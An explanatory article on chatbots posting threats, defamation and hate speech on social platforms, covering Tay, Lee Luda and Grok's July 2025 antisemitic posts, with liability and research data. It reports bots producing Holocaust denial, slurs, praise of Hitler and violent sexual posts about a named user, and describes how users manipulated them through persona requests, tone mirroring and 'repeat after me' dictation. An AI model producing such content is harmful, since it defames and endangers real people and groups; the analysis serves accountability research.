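# Threatening, defamatory and violent statements by chatbots on social platforms, and who answers for them

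## How a chatbot speaks on a social platform, and who stands behind it

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Most people use them in a private window, but social platforms have also built them into their services, where they reply in private messages or public threads. Since Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, several of these bots have threatened, defamed or insulted people, or praised violence. These episodes are content-safety incidents, in which a deployed AI product outputs material that harms or abuses people, or that breaks the law or the operator's own rules. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot and its account, and it may also own the platform.

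Many of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 involve Grok, a chatbot developed by the company xAI that answers users on X (formerly Twitter).

### From a tag to a public post

Grok is a reply bot, a chatbot with its own account that posts public answers when users tag it. It was integrated into X on 7 March 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026). Since then, users have been able to bring it into any thread by writing @grok.

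Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street and another user writes underneath, "@grok is this real?" Software detects the tag and fetches the thread, because the question makes no sense without the photograph. According to X's help page, Grok can also search public posts and the web, and determines when to do so. The software then adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. The thread, any search results and the system prompt make up the context, which is everything the model uses to generate its reply. A filter, typically a smaller program that scores text for slurs or threats, may then check the reply and block it if the score is above some threshold. If the reply isn't blocked, the @grok account posts it under the question.

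Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes between a tag and its answer. But not every tag gets one. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found that about 62% of the posts mentioning @grok from August to November 2025 received an answer.

Problems can arise at any stage before the last. The user can ask for something abusive. The thread and the retrieved posts come from strangers, and the chatbot can repeat their claims unchecked. In one exchange about illegal guns in Ontario, Grok supported its account of the black market partly with X users' posts about it. The operator's instructions can also be at fault, and outsiders have only a partial view of them. xAI keeps a public GitHub repository of the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot, under one of the company's later names, SpaceXAI. But after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, the programmer Simon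 Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed for them was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand at the time, so the public copy could differ from the prompt in use.

A private chat follows much the same steps, but only the user who asked sees the answer. X offers both private and public answers. Mei and colleagues describe how a user who clicks the Grok button on a post gets an explanation in a separate chat window, while a user who writes "@grok" gets an answer that anyone in the thread can read. Most other platforms have kept their assistants to private chats, as Meta has largely done with Meta AI on Instagram. An offensive public answer can reach the person it is about, along with that person's friends, employer and opponents. The audience also changes what people ask for, since a user in a public quarrel may want the bot to humiliate someone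 while others watch.

That audience is usually small. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions, and Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views 48 hours after posting. Their mean was 147, because a minority of replies reached far more people than the rest. The posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. A small audience is some comfort to a person the bot has insulted, but less to one it has falsely accused. A false accusation can do damage even if its only reader is a client or a landlord, and anyone can copy and repost it.

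### Kinds of harmful statement

"Harmful" covers several things that the law keeps apart. The examples below are invented, as are Anna Berg and the Ruritanians.

| Kind | Example | Distinguishing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Anna Berg, I know your tram stop. On Friday I will break your legs." | Announces violence against someone |
| Defamation | "Anna Berg stole €40,000 from her employer." (She did not.) | States a falsehood as fact and damages a reputation |
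| Insult | "Anna Berg is a brainless clown." | Expresses contempt, with nothing to prove or disprove |
| Hate speech | "Ruritanians are vermin. Drive them out." | Attacks people for the group they belong to |
| Violent description | A scene in which an intruder beats Anna Berg in her kitchen | Depicts violence without announcing it |

The legal differences follow from the injury. A threat works through fear, so the criminal law can step in before any blow falls. American courts protect a great deal of ugly speech but not a true threat, which is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence. With defamation the injury is to a reputation, and the case turns on whether the statement is false and whether anyone besides its target read it. The usual remedies are damages or an order not to repeat the claim. (A private chat is no safe harbour here: if a user asks about Anna Berg and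 the bot invents a theft, the user is already a third party who has read it.)

An insult contains no claim that a court could check, so American law mostly doesn't punish it, but section 185 of the German criminal code makes it an offence. Germany also punishes incitement to hatred against parts of the population, while the United States has no general exception to free speech for hate speech. Violent description, as in crime novels, is lawful nearly everywhere. When the victim described is a real, named person, it can become harassment or a threat, depending heavily on the wording and circumstances.

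These rules were developed for human speakers and fit chatbots poorly. In American threat prosecutions, for example, the state must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat. Courts have no settled way to apply that test to a language model, and Grok cannot physically attack anyone. The question of responsibility therefore shifts to the people and companies involved with the model.

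### Who might answer for a reply

Four parties might answer for what a chatbot posts. The user tagged the bot and may have asked for exactly what it said. The model's developer chose the training data and shaped how readily the model complies with requests. The account's operator wrote the system prompt and decided which filters to run, if any. The platform showed the reply to readers and can remove it.

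How blame is divided among them depends on how the statement arose. If a user writes "@grok tell everyone Anna Berg is a thief" and the bot does so, the user is an obvious person to blame, but not the only one. If the user asks in good faith who Anna Berg is and the model invents the accusation, the user has done nothing wrong, and blame shifts towards the developer and operator. If the model repeats the accusation from a post it retrieved, a fifth person, whoever started the rumour, may also share the blame.

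Many countries give platforms intermediary immunity, which protects them from liability for what others post. The American version is Section 230. This defence rests on the premise that someone else is the author, which can be challenged when the platform's own company, or a sister company, runs the bot.

Grok's developer, its operator and the platform came under common ownership in stages. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year after he bought Twitter, and the model's developer and the platform were still separate companies for the first three weeks of public tagging in March 2025. xAI acquired X Holdings, the platform's parent, effective 28 March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI's holding company effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Both firms were privately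 held at the time of the second deal, which Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, described as massive and unconventional. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

The company's name then changed twice within four months. xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026). Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported the planned second change on 4 October, after President Trump had urged the world to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 27 October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) identified the contracting company as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

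The mergers changed control of the businesses less than their dates suggest. SpaceX accounts for both as transactions between entities under common control, and it expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. The mergers also did not turn the businesses into a single legal person. A parent company does not automatically owe what its subsidiary owes, so a claimant still has to pick the right defendant, and the companies' own documents leave that choice open to argument. The developer publishes the @grok prompts, but its terms exclude Grok on X and refer users to X's terms. X's help page describes Grok as an addition to X's own functions that runs on xAI's model.

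### What users ask for, and how often it goes wrong

Two research groups collected Grok's public replies in its first months on X. Bobek and colleagues took a random sample of 452,045 posts by Grok between 7 March and 28 May 2025. After removing incomplete exchanges, they had 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply. Nearly 80% of the prompts were replies in existing threads. The researchers used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to sort the prompts by purpose. The most common were requests for information (36.6%), followed by requests to verify a claim (17.8%), debate (12.5%) and humour (9.9%).

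Harassment accounted for 0.4%, or about 700 prompts. The category is broad, with examples as mild as "Define woke for this idiot", and it describes what the user wanted, regardless of how Grok responded. The figure could also be far off, because the category is small and the model's average balanced accuracy was 0.77 when checked against 500 pairs that two research assistants labelled by hand.

Grok's heavy use for fact-checking matters particularly for defamation. Users consult it to settle factual disputes, so a false statement about a person, made in an authoritative tone, is more likely to pass as fact than a jibe from an anonymous account. Bobek and colleagues cite a comparison by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time.

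*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is the main source on the failures themselves. It covers 1,098,394 posts by users and Grok in 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. In its analysis, Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxic language, flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. It flagged 150 for obscenity, 117 for general toxicity, 63 for insults and 36 for sexually explicit text, but none for threats or attacks on people's identity.

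Three annotators then read all 366 replies to see what had led up to each. The failures clustered around two patterns. The first is persona adoption, in which a user tells Grok to play a character and Grok drops its usual restraint to match. In one thread, Grok complied when a user asked it to translate a message of condolence after floods in Nepal, with curse words, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. The second is tone mirroring, in which Grok copies the user's tone without being told to. One user swore at Grok with a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok explained the muscle chemistry correctly but with profanities of its own. Users need no technical skill to trigger either pattern. In both, the user introduces the abusive language, which the developer and operator can cite in their defence, but it is predictable that users of a social platform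 will do this.

The zero result for threats is less reliable than it looks. Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a "conservative lower bound" because the worst replies may have disappeared from X before anyone collected them. A platform removes its most notorious posts first, so deletion disproportionately removes the cases that matter most here. Ordinary losses are also large. When Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve 41,735 Grok replies after 48 hours, they could recover only 85%. In most of the deleted cases they spot-checked, the user's prompt was gone too.

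Sampling adds to the gap. Migliarini and colleagues collected about 150 conversations per six-hour block in July and the first week of August 2025, while they adjusted their collection software, compared with up to 300 in most other months. Their count of threats is zero, although Grok published violent posts about a named person in July.

The 0.09% is best read as a rate of foul language in the replies that survived, not as an estimate of defamation, partly because of how the software counted. Once a reply scored above 0.9 for toxicity, the software tried the specific labels in a fixed order and kept the first that fitted. Obscenity came before threat, so a reply that was both would have counted as obscene. The annotators would probably have noticed a blunt threat among the 366, though they were reading for causes. Detoxify's models covered English and six other languages, but not Arabic,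 Hindi, Japanese or German. Toxicity scores also don't measure truth, so the program would very likely have let through "Anna Berg stole €40,000 from her employer", which contains no rude word.

Even that rate adds up to many toxic replies. Mei and colleagues counted a mean of 13,088 Grok replies an hour between August and November 2025, or about 314,000 a day. If 0.09% of those were toxic by Detoxify's measure, Grok posted roughly 280 toxic replies a day, which would come to about 100,000 in a year. This calculation applies a rate from one sample to a volume from another, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Much of the total would be swearing that users had requested.

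## Tay on Twitter and Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger

Well before Grok, two chatbots with the personas of young women made international news for producing hate speech. Microsoft's Tay lasted 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016, and Lee Luda, from the South Korean start-up ScatterLab, lasted about three weeks on Facebook Messenger in the winter of 2020–21. Of the two companies, only ScatterLab is known to have paid a legal penalty, and that was for using people's private messages.

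### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search engine team built Tay to study conversation. The bot had the persona of a 19-year-old American, the account name @TayandYou and the slogan "The AI with zero chill". It answered people who tweeted at it and could turn their photographs into captioned memes. Its website carried the promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

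Microsoft had some reason for confidence in Tay, because Xiaoice, a similar bot it ran in China, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Tay also had some safeguards. It gave only safe, prepared answers on certain subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014.

Tay went live on 23 March 2016. Within hours some users were sending it racist and misogynist messages, and it was posting similar ones to other people. By the time Microsoft suspended the account, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute. The share of those tweets that was abusive is unclear, partly because Microsoft soon began deleting the worst ones.

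The easiest way to get an offensive tweet out of Tay was to dictate it. When a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, Tay posted the sentence under its own name. Users produced many of Tay's inflammatory tweets this way, so those tweets are not evidence of what it had learned. Microsoft has not said publicly whether its engineers built this function in or the bot picked it up from conversation.

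Other tweets need a different explanation. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". It also wrote that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, "isn't a real woman". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described how Tay progressed over those hours from parroting users to generating offensive conversation of its own.

The public record doesn't establish that Twitter users taught Tay to make these statements in an afternoon. Microsoft had built the bot largely from anonymised public data, with extra material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay's answer about the Holocaust could therefore have come from that day's users, from text collected before the launch, or from a stock phrase that happened to fit the question. Outsiders can't tell which without Tay's logs or a technical account of how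 it learned.

Tay may not have generated all of its tweets itself. After the trouble began, several users received almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had started to influence or edit Tay's posts.

### Microsoft's two explanations

Microsoft changed its account of the cause within a day. On Thursday 24 March a spokesperson put the fault entirely on users, telling eWeek that Tay's behaviour resulted from "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

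Microsoft apologized on Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. Lee still described a coordinated attack, but said it had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He wrote that the company had filtered and stress-tested the bot before release and had prepared for many types of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" for this attack. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. He did not say what the vulnerability was. It could have been the "repeat after me" function, or a learning process that gave too much weight to strangers' messages.

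Lee's version is the more convincing of the two. Twitter had plenty of trolls in 2016, and a company that invites the public to shape a bot's speech can expect some of them to accept the invitation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy found Tay's behaviour understandable for a related reason: the bot was mimicking people who were being offensive on purpose, and Microsoft hadn't given it any grasp of what was inappropriate. (xAI offered an explanation much like Microsoft's nine years later, after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.)

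Lee also wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing, and it tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. It then got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and released a successor called Zo in December 2016.

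### Lee Luda's borrowed sentences

ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, on 23 December 2020, according to PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021). The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old university student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021).

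Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and found them "disgusting", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). Luda also used a racial slur for Black people, and when a user asked about trans people it replied, "Yuck, I really hate them". South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm takes down LGBT hating chatbot over hate* also reports accusations that Luda was bigoted towards disabled people and the #MeToo movement.

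Unlike Tay, Luda wrote to one person at a time, so the public learned of its replies through screenshots that users shared. A press report kept by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, names two of these users, an art critic and a professor of public policy. Such screenshots are decent evidence that Luda sent the messages, but they don't reliably show how often it did so or how far users had steered the conversation beforehand.

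On Monday 11 January 2021 ScatterLab apologised for the discriminatory remarks and announced it would suspend the service. Much of the coverage explained that Luda had "learned" hatred from humans, and a privacy investigation later established that this was literally true.

ScatterLab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed users' conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, summarised the investigation in *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. According to that summary, the company trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from those conversations, sent by 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also filled a response database with 100 million messages from the conversations, all written by women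 in their twenties, and Luda answered users by selecting a message from that database.

So when Luda expressed disgust at a minority, the sentence had probably first appeared in some woman's private chat, where it may have been about something else. "Yuck, I really hate them" could have been about cockroaches. Such sentences would also have been hard to filter. ScatterLab would not have found this one by searching the database for slurs before the launch, because it contains none and becomes hateful only as an answer to a question about trans people. A useful filter would have had to judge the question and the answer together.

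### What the privacy regulator punished

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January, the day after ScatterLab's announcement. On 28 April 2021 it ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900). Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) lists 55.5 million won as a surcharge and 47.8 million as an administrative fine. The total was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages ScatterLab had used.

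The commission's main finding was that ScatterLab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them, without users' consent. The privacy policies of the two apps listed "new service development" among the purposes of data collection, and the company treated logging in as agreement. The lawyer Park (2021) explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service’s Violation of the PIPA* why the commission rejected this. Users could not have foreseen from that phrase a service that might reveal their conversations to other people, so they could hardly have agreed to one. They also risked harm that they couldn't predict, including losing control of their own information.

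A second finding concerned material ScatterLab had published on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rather than Luda's chats. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company shared AI models there together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 place names, people's gender and whether the two correspondents were friends or lovers. Article 28-2(2) of the Personal Information Protection Act forbids including information that could identify a particular person in pseudonymised data given to third parties. The company was also accused of collecting data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. The commission found eight violations in all and ordered ScatterLab to correct them.

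The findings that the Future of Privacy Forum and Park describe do not depend on what Luda said about lesbians, Black people or anyone else. ScatterLab would still have used the messages without valid consent if the bot had always been polite. The consent case over the response database depended on where the replies came from, so it would have disappeared if the company's own staff had written them all, including the hateful ones.

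Data protection law applied because the chat logs contained personal data. As Park explains, South Korea had no statute specifically for unstructured data such as chat logs, so each part of a log fell under whichever law covered its contents. The Personal Information Protection Act, which generally requires consent, covered names, phone numbers and addresses. The Personal Information Protection Commission was in place to enforce the act. It had become a central government agency in August 2020, when it took over privacy functions previously spread among several bodies, according to Asia Economy's *1st Anniversary Press Conference of the Personal Information Protection Commission*. It could establish the violations from privacy policies and databases, without deciding whether a chatbot can intend anything.

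Speech law offered much less. South Korea had no general anti-discrimination law in 2021. Its criminal code punishes insult and defamation, but those offences mainly protect identifiable people and require some publicity, whereas Luda had disparaged whole groups in private chats.

The privacy decision was also difficult. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed. Park expected it to place a heavy burden on companies that need large amounts of training data, because a company can't describe in detail a service it hasn't yet invented. The law does allow firms to develop new services with pseudonymised data, but Park considers it very difficult in practice to find and remove every personal detail in billions of informal messages. This is a fair concern about AI training in general, but a weak defence of ScatterLab, which had left even phone numbers in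 the data and built a product that could send one person's private message to a stranger.

Around 400 users also filed a class action in January 2021, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 106*. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs in a class action over the same data. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the court rejected ScatterLab's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training the bot counted as scientific research, which would have removed the need for consent. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the awards ranged from 100,000 won ($73) to 400,000 won per person and that ScatterLab appealed. Even the smallest award is more than 500 times the regulator's penalty per person, though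 only people who sue can collect it.

ScatterLab officially relaunched Luda in October 2022 on Nutty, its own app. The new version generated its replies with a language model instead of selecting them from people's private messages, and the company pseudonymised its training data. These changes addressed the privacy complaint. ScatterLab also added software to detect abusive conversations, with warnings and temporary blocks for users who persisted. This addressed the hate speech, which the regulator had not required ScatterLab to fix to settle the consent problem.

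### Where the companies put the fault

Microsoft blamed hostile users and then, a day later, its own failure to anticipate them. ScatterLab first blamed Luda's immaturity, calling it "a childlike AI" that had only just started talking to people and still had a lot to learn, in a statement reproduced by Listening2Lesbians' *South Korea AI chatbot pulled after it started hating lesbians* (2021). A child is a poor comparison for a program that picked its answers from a database its makers had filled. South Koreans argued over whether to blame the people who had misused the bot or the company that had failed to filter it. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing firm Socar, blamed the company, saying it should have taken precautions against hate speech before the launch, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

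Civic groups petitioned the National Human Rights Commission of Korea to investigate Luda's language about women and minorities and called for changes to the law, according to Daum News' *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*. The privacy commission's decision and the 2025 judgment dealt with data and did not address that language.

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on Tay's tweets. Most of them would have been lawful in the United States if a person had posted them. Germany can punish public Holocaust denial, but a prosecutor there would have had to work out who had made the statement "It was made up." Twitter and Facebook were in a simpler position than X is with Grok, because an unrelated company had built and operated each bot. No court had to settle whether a company such as Microsoft counts as having made a statement that a stranger dictated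 and its bot published, as happened with the "repeat after me" tweets.

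## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about animals, taxes and baseball. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that white farmers there are being killed in an organised campaign. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok replied that the genocide claim was "highly debated" and didn't mention baseball.

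xAI gave its explanation the next evening. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout 'white genocide'* found that the explanation left more questions than it answered. xAI didn't name the employee, and according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* it didn't disclose what had happened to the staff involved.

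Grok told users that its prompt required it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cautions that language models are not reliable sources on their own prompts. The baseball reply also doesn't look much like the result of such an instruction, since it added that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined".

In the same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the same modification. An instruction to give a specific response on one topic seems unlikely to have caused this, unless it was worded much more broadly than xAI described.

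xAI promised three safeguards. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock to catch what its automated systems missed. It had reason to worry about reviews. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin had blamed a newcomer from OpenAI who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Users had spotted the problem before the company did on both occasions.

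### From 4 to 12 July

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. On 4 July he said xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

Over the holiday weekend xAI changed Grok's published prompt. It added one line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and another telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that xAI made the change on Monday 7 July. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the "politically incorrect" instruction was in place by Sunday 6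 July. Both may be right, because eWeek counted several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

Users noticed a political shift in Grok's answers before they noticed anything worse. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental". It then told the same user that electing more Republicans "isn't inherently bad". Zvi reproduces the exchange in *No, Grok, No*.

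The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes an early antisemitic reply that was already in the press on Sunday. A user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected subversive themes into films, and Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

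The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. Floods in Texas had just killed more than 100 people, including children at a Christian summer camp, and a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists". When a user asked Grok about a picture, "who is this lady?", Grok named Steinberg, called her a radical leftist and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Gruber (2025), quoting Gizmodo, explains that neo-Nazis on X post the phrase under Jewish surnames to suggest that Jews are behind everything bad. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok had also misidentified the woman.

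When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Another user asked why Hitler would be effective, and Grok described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps. It also called itself MechaHitler and posted violent sexual fantasies about an X user, Will Stancil. According to a letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

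xAI switched off the bot's written replies at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. For a while Grok could answer only with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). Staff deleted several posts that day, as CBS News reported, and took the "politically incorrect" line out of the prompt. That evening the Grok account announced that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. The deletions were incomplete: two or three days later, members of the House of Representatives complained that "countless" such posts were still up.

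On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, as planned. xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July, California time. "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced," it wrote, as quoted by Gold in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

### The instructions xAI blamed

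The apology came with a post-mortem explaining what had gone wrong and what xAI had changed. *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical part. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had added instructions the company had retired to the text the model read. They stayed active for 16 hours.

The old set had eleven instructions. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, in which engineers remove one component at a time to see whether the fault persists. It settled on three. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and "reflect that in your response". The last told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

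None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the one about tone could pass for ordinary advice on manners. They do damage because a language model predicts text from its context. Its training text includes posts from extremist forums, so it can continue a hateful thread as well as a harmless one. Later training makes hateful continuations much less likely, and a careful system prompt helps keep them unlikely. An instruction to match the tone of the thread works against both. If users in a thread are trading antisemitic insinuations about Jewish surnames, the reply that best matches their tone is another insinuation.

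Grok's insinuating replies then become part of the thread it reads when the next user tags it. In one of the screenshots in Gizmodo's *Round Them Up*, a user remarked that it was "every damn time with them" and asked for more examples, and Grok supplied three names. The instruction not to repeat what a post already contained may have contributed, because a model that must agree with the users in a thread and also add something new will produce fresh examples. Another of the eleven lines required Grok to mention any related news or "backstory". That would also encourage new examples, though xAI didn't list it among the instructions it blamed.

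xAI's account of the mechanism is therefore plausible, and outside experts described similar effects. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

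### How well the explanation holds up

The 16 hours fit the Hitler posts. They don't fit the reply about Hollywood, which was in the press more than a day before the faulty update went live. The weekend's change to the published prompt is a better candidate for that one, and the technical part of the post-mortem leaves it out, although xAI thought the "politically incorrect" line suspicious enough to remove on the Tuesday. (It didn't stay out for long. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found that xAI had dropped the permission from Grok 3's prompt but included it in Grok 4's.)

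xAI's timetable is also awkward for the safeguards of May. The company said that it noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and "immediately began investigating". It switched the bot off at 3:13 in the afternoon, so Grok went on posting for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong. Finding the exact cause may well take that long, but stopping the replies didn't depend on finding it. The review requirement didn't help either. xAI had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without approval, and this time, on its own account, nobody had edited the prompt. A change elsewhere in the code had attached old text to it.

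#### What the published prompts can check

The GitHub repository confirms some of the story. The weekend's new lines were public there, which is how journalists could report them before the Hitler posts. The repository also partly supports the description of the instructions as "deprecated". The eleven instructions include the statement that Grok is "extremely skeptical" and doesn't "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a May report by the technology site The Verge, quotes the same words from the prompt xAI had just published for the @grok bot. At least part of the text that came back in July was therefore older.

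Willison couldn't find the line about offending people who are politically correct in the repository. Its absence doesn't prove that xAI invented it, because the company began publishing prompts only in May, and a line retired before then would never have appeared. But outsiders have only xAI's word that this instruction, the most provocative of the three, existed. They also can't use the repository to check whether the ablations came out as xAI described, and would need the company's test results to do so.

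#### Users, threads and the model

Musk emphasized the role of users. He said Grok was too compliant and blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Some of the posts support his account. In one quoted in the House members' letter, Grok wrote "if forced, MechaHitler" and dismissed "Gigajew" as the worse name, which reads like an answer to someone who had made it choose between them. The user who asked for more "Steinberg-like" examples was also deliberately seeking such posts.

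"Who is this lady?" is a neutral question, yet Grok answered it with an antisemitic remark. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. In its written explanation, xAI blamed "existing X user posts" as well as the person who tags the bot, which accounts for these cases better than Musk's explanation does. But the troll's post insulted dead children and was not itself antisemitic, so either someone else in the thread had already commented on the surname or the model added that on its own. Because posts were deleted, it is difficult to tell which.

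The weakest part of xAI's case is its claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". In an August letter to House members, quoted by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the model's parameters, training data and fine-tuning had not changed and that the whole affair was "a bug, plain and simple". Some outsiders had suspected otherwise. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had probably begun quietly rolling out its new model, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Grok's own output attributed the fault to "an earlier model iteration" at about the time xAI was switching the chatbot off. No public evidence contradicts Lim on this point, and xAI reported no trouble in other services running on the same model, which lends her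 account some support.

But an unchanged model can still be part of the problem. The three lines told Grok to be blunt and engaging and to match its surroundings. The surname trope and the case for Hitler's methods had to come from somewhere else, either the threads or what the model had learned. The House members asked why, if removing some filters makes Grok produce Nazi ideology, people shouldn't conclude that the tendency lies in its training data and weights. Lim's reply that nobody had altered the model doesn't answer that question.

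There are reasons to think that an edited prompt does not fully explain Grok's posts. Mahadevan noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. In June, before the incident, Musk had complained of "far too much garbage" in the data behind such models, according to Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan*. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, also doubts that an edited prompt is enough to explain Grok's behaviour that week. The New York Times' tests of successive versions of Grok, as summarised by The Decoder, suggest that there are limits to what prompts can change. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

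The most likely explanation combines the two. The retired instructions triggered the posts of 8 July, and the model's training had exposed it to plenty of extremist material without making it resistant enough to reproducing it. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it controls the model.

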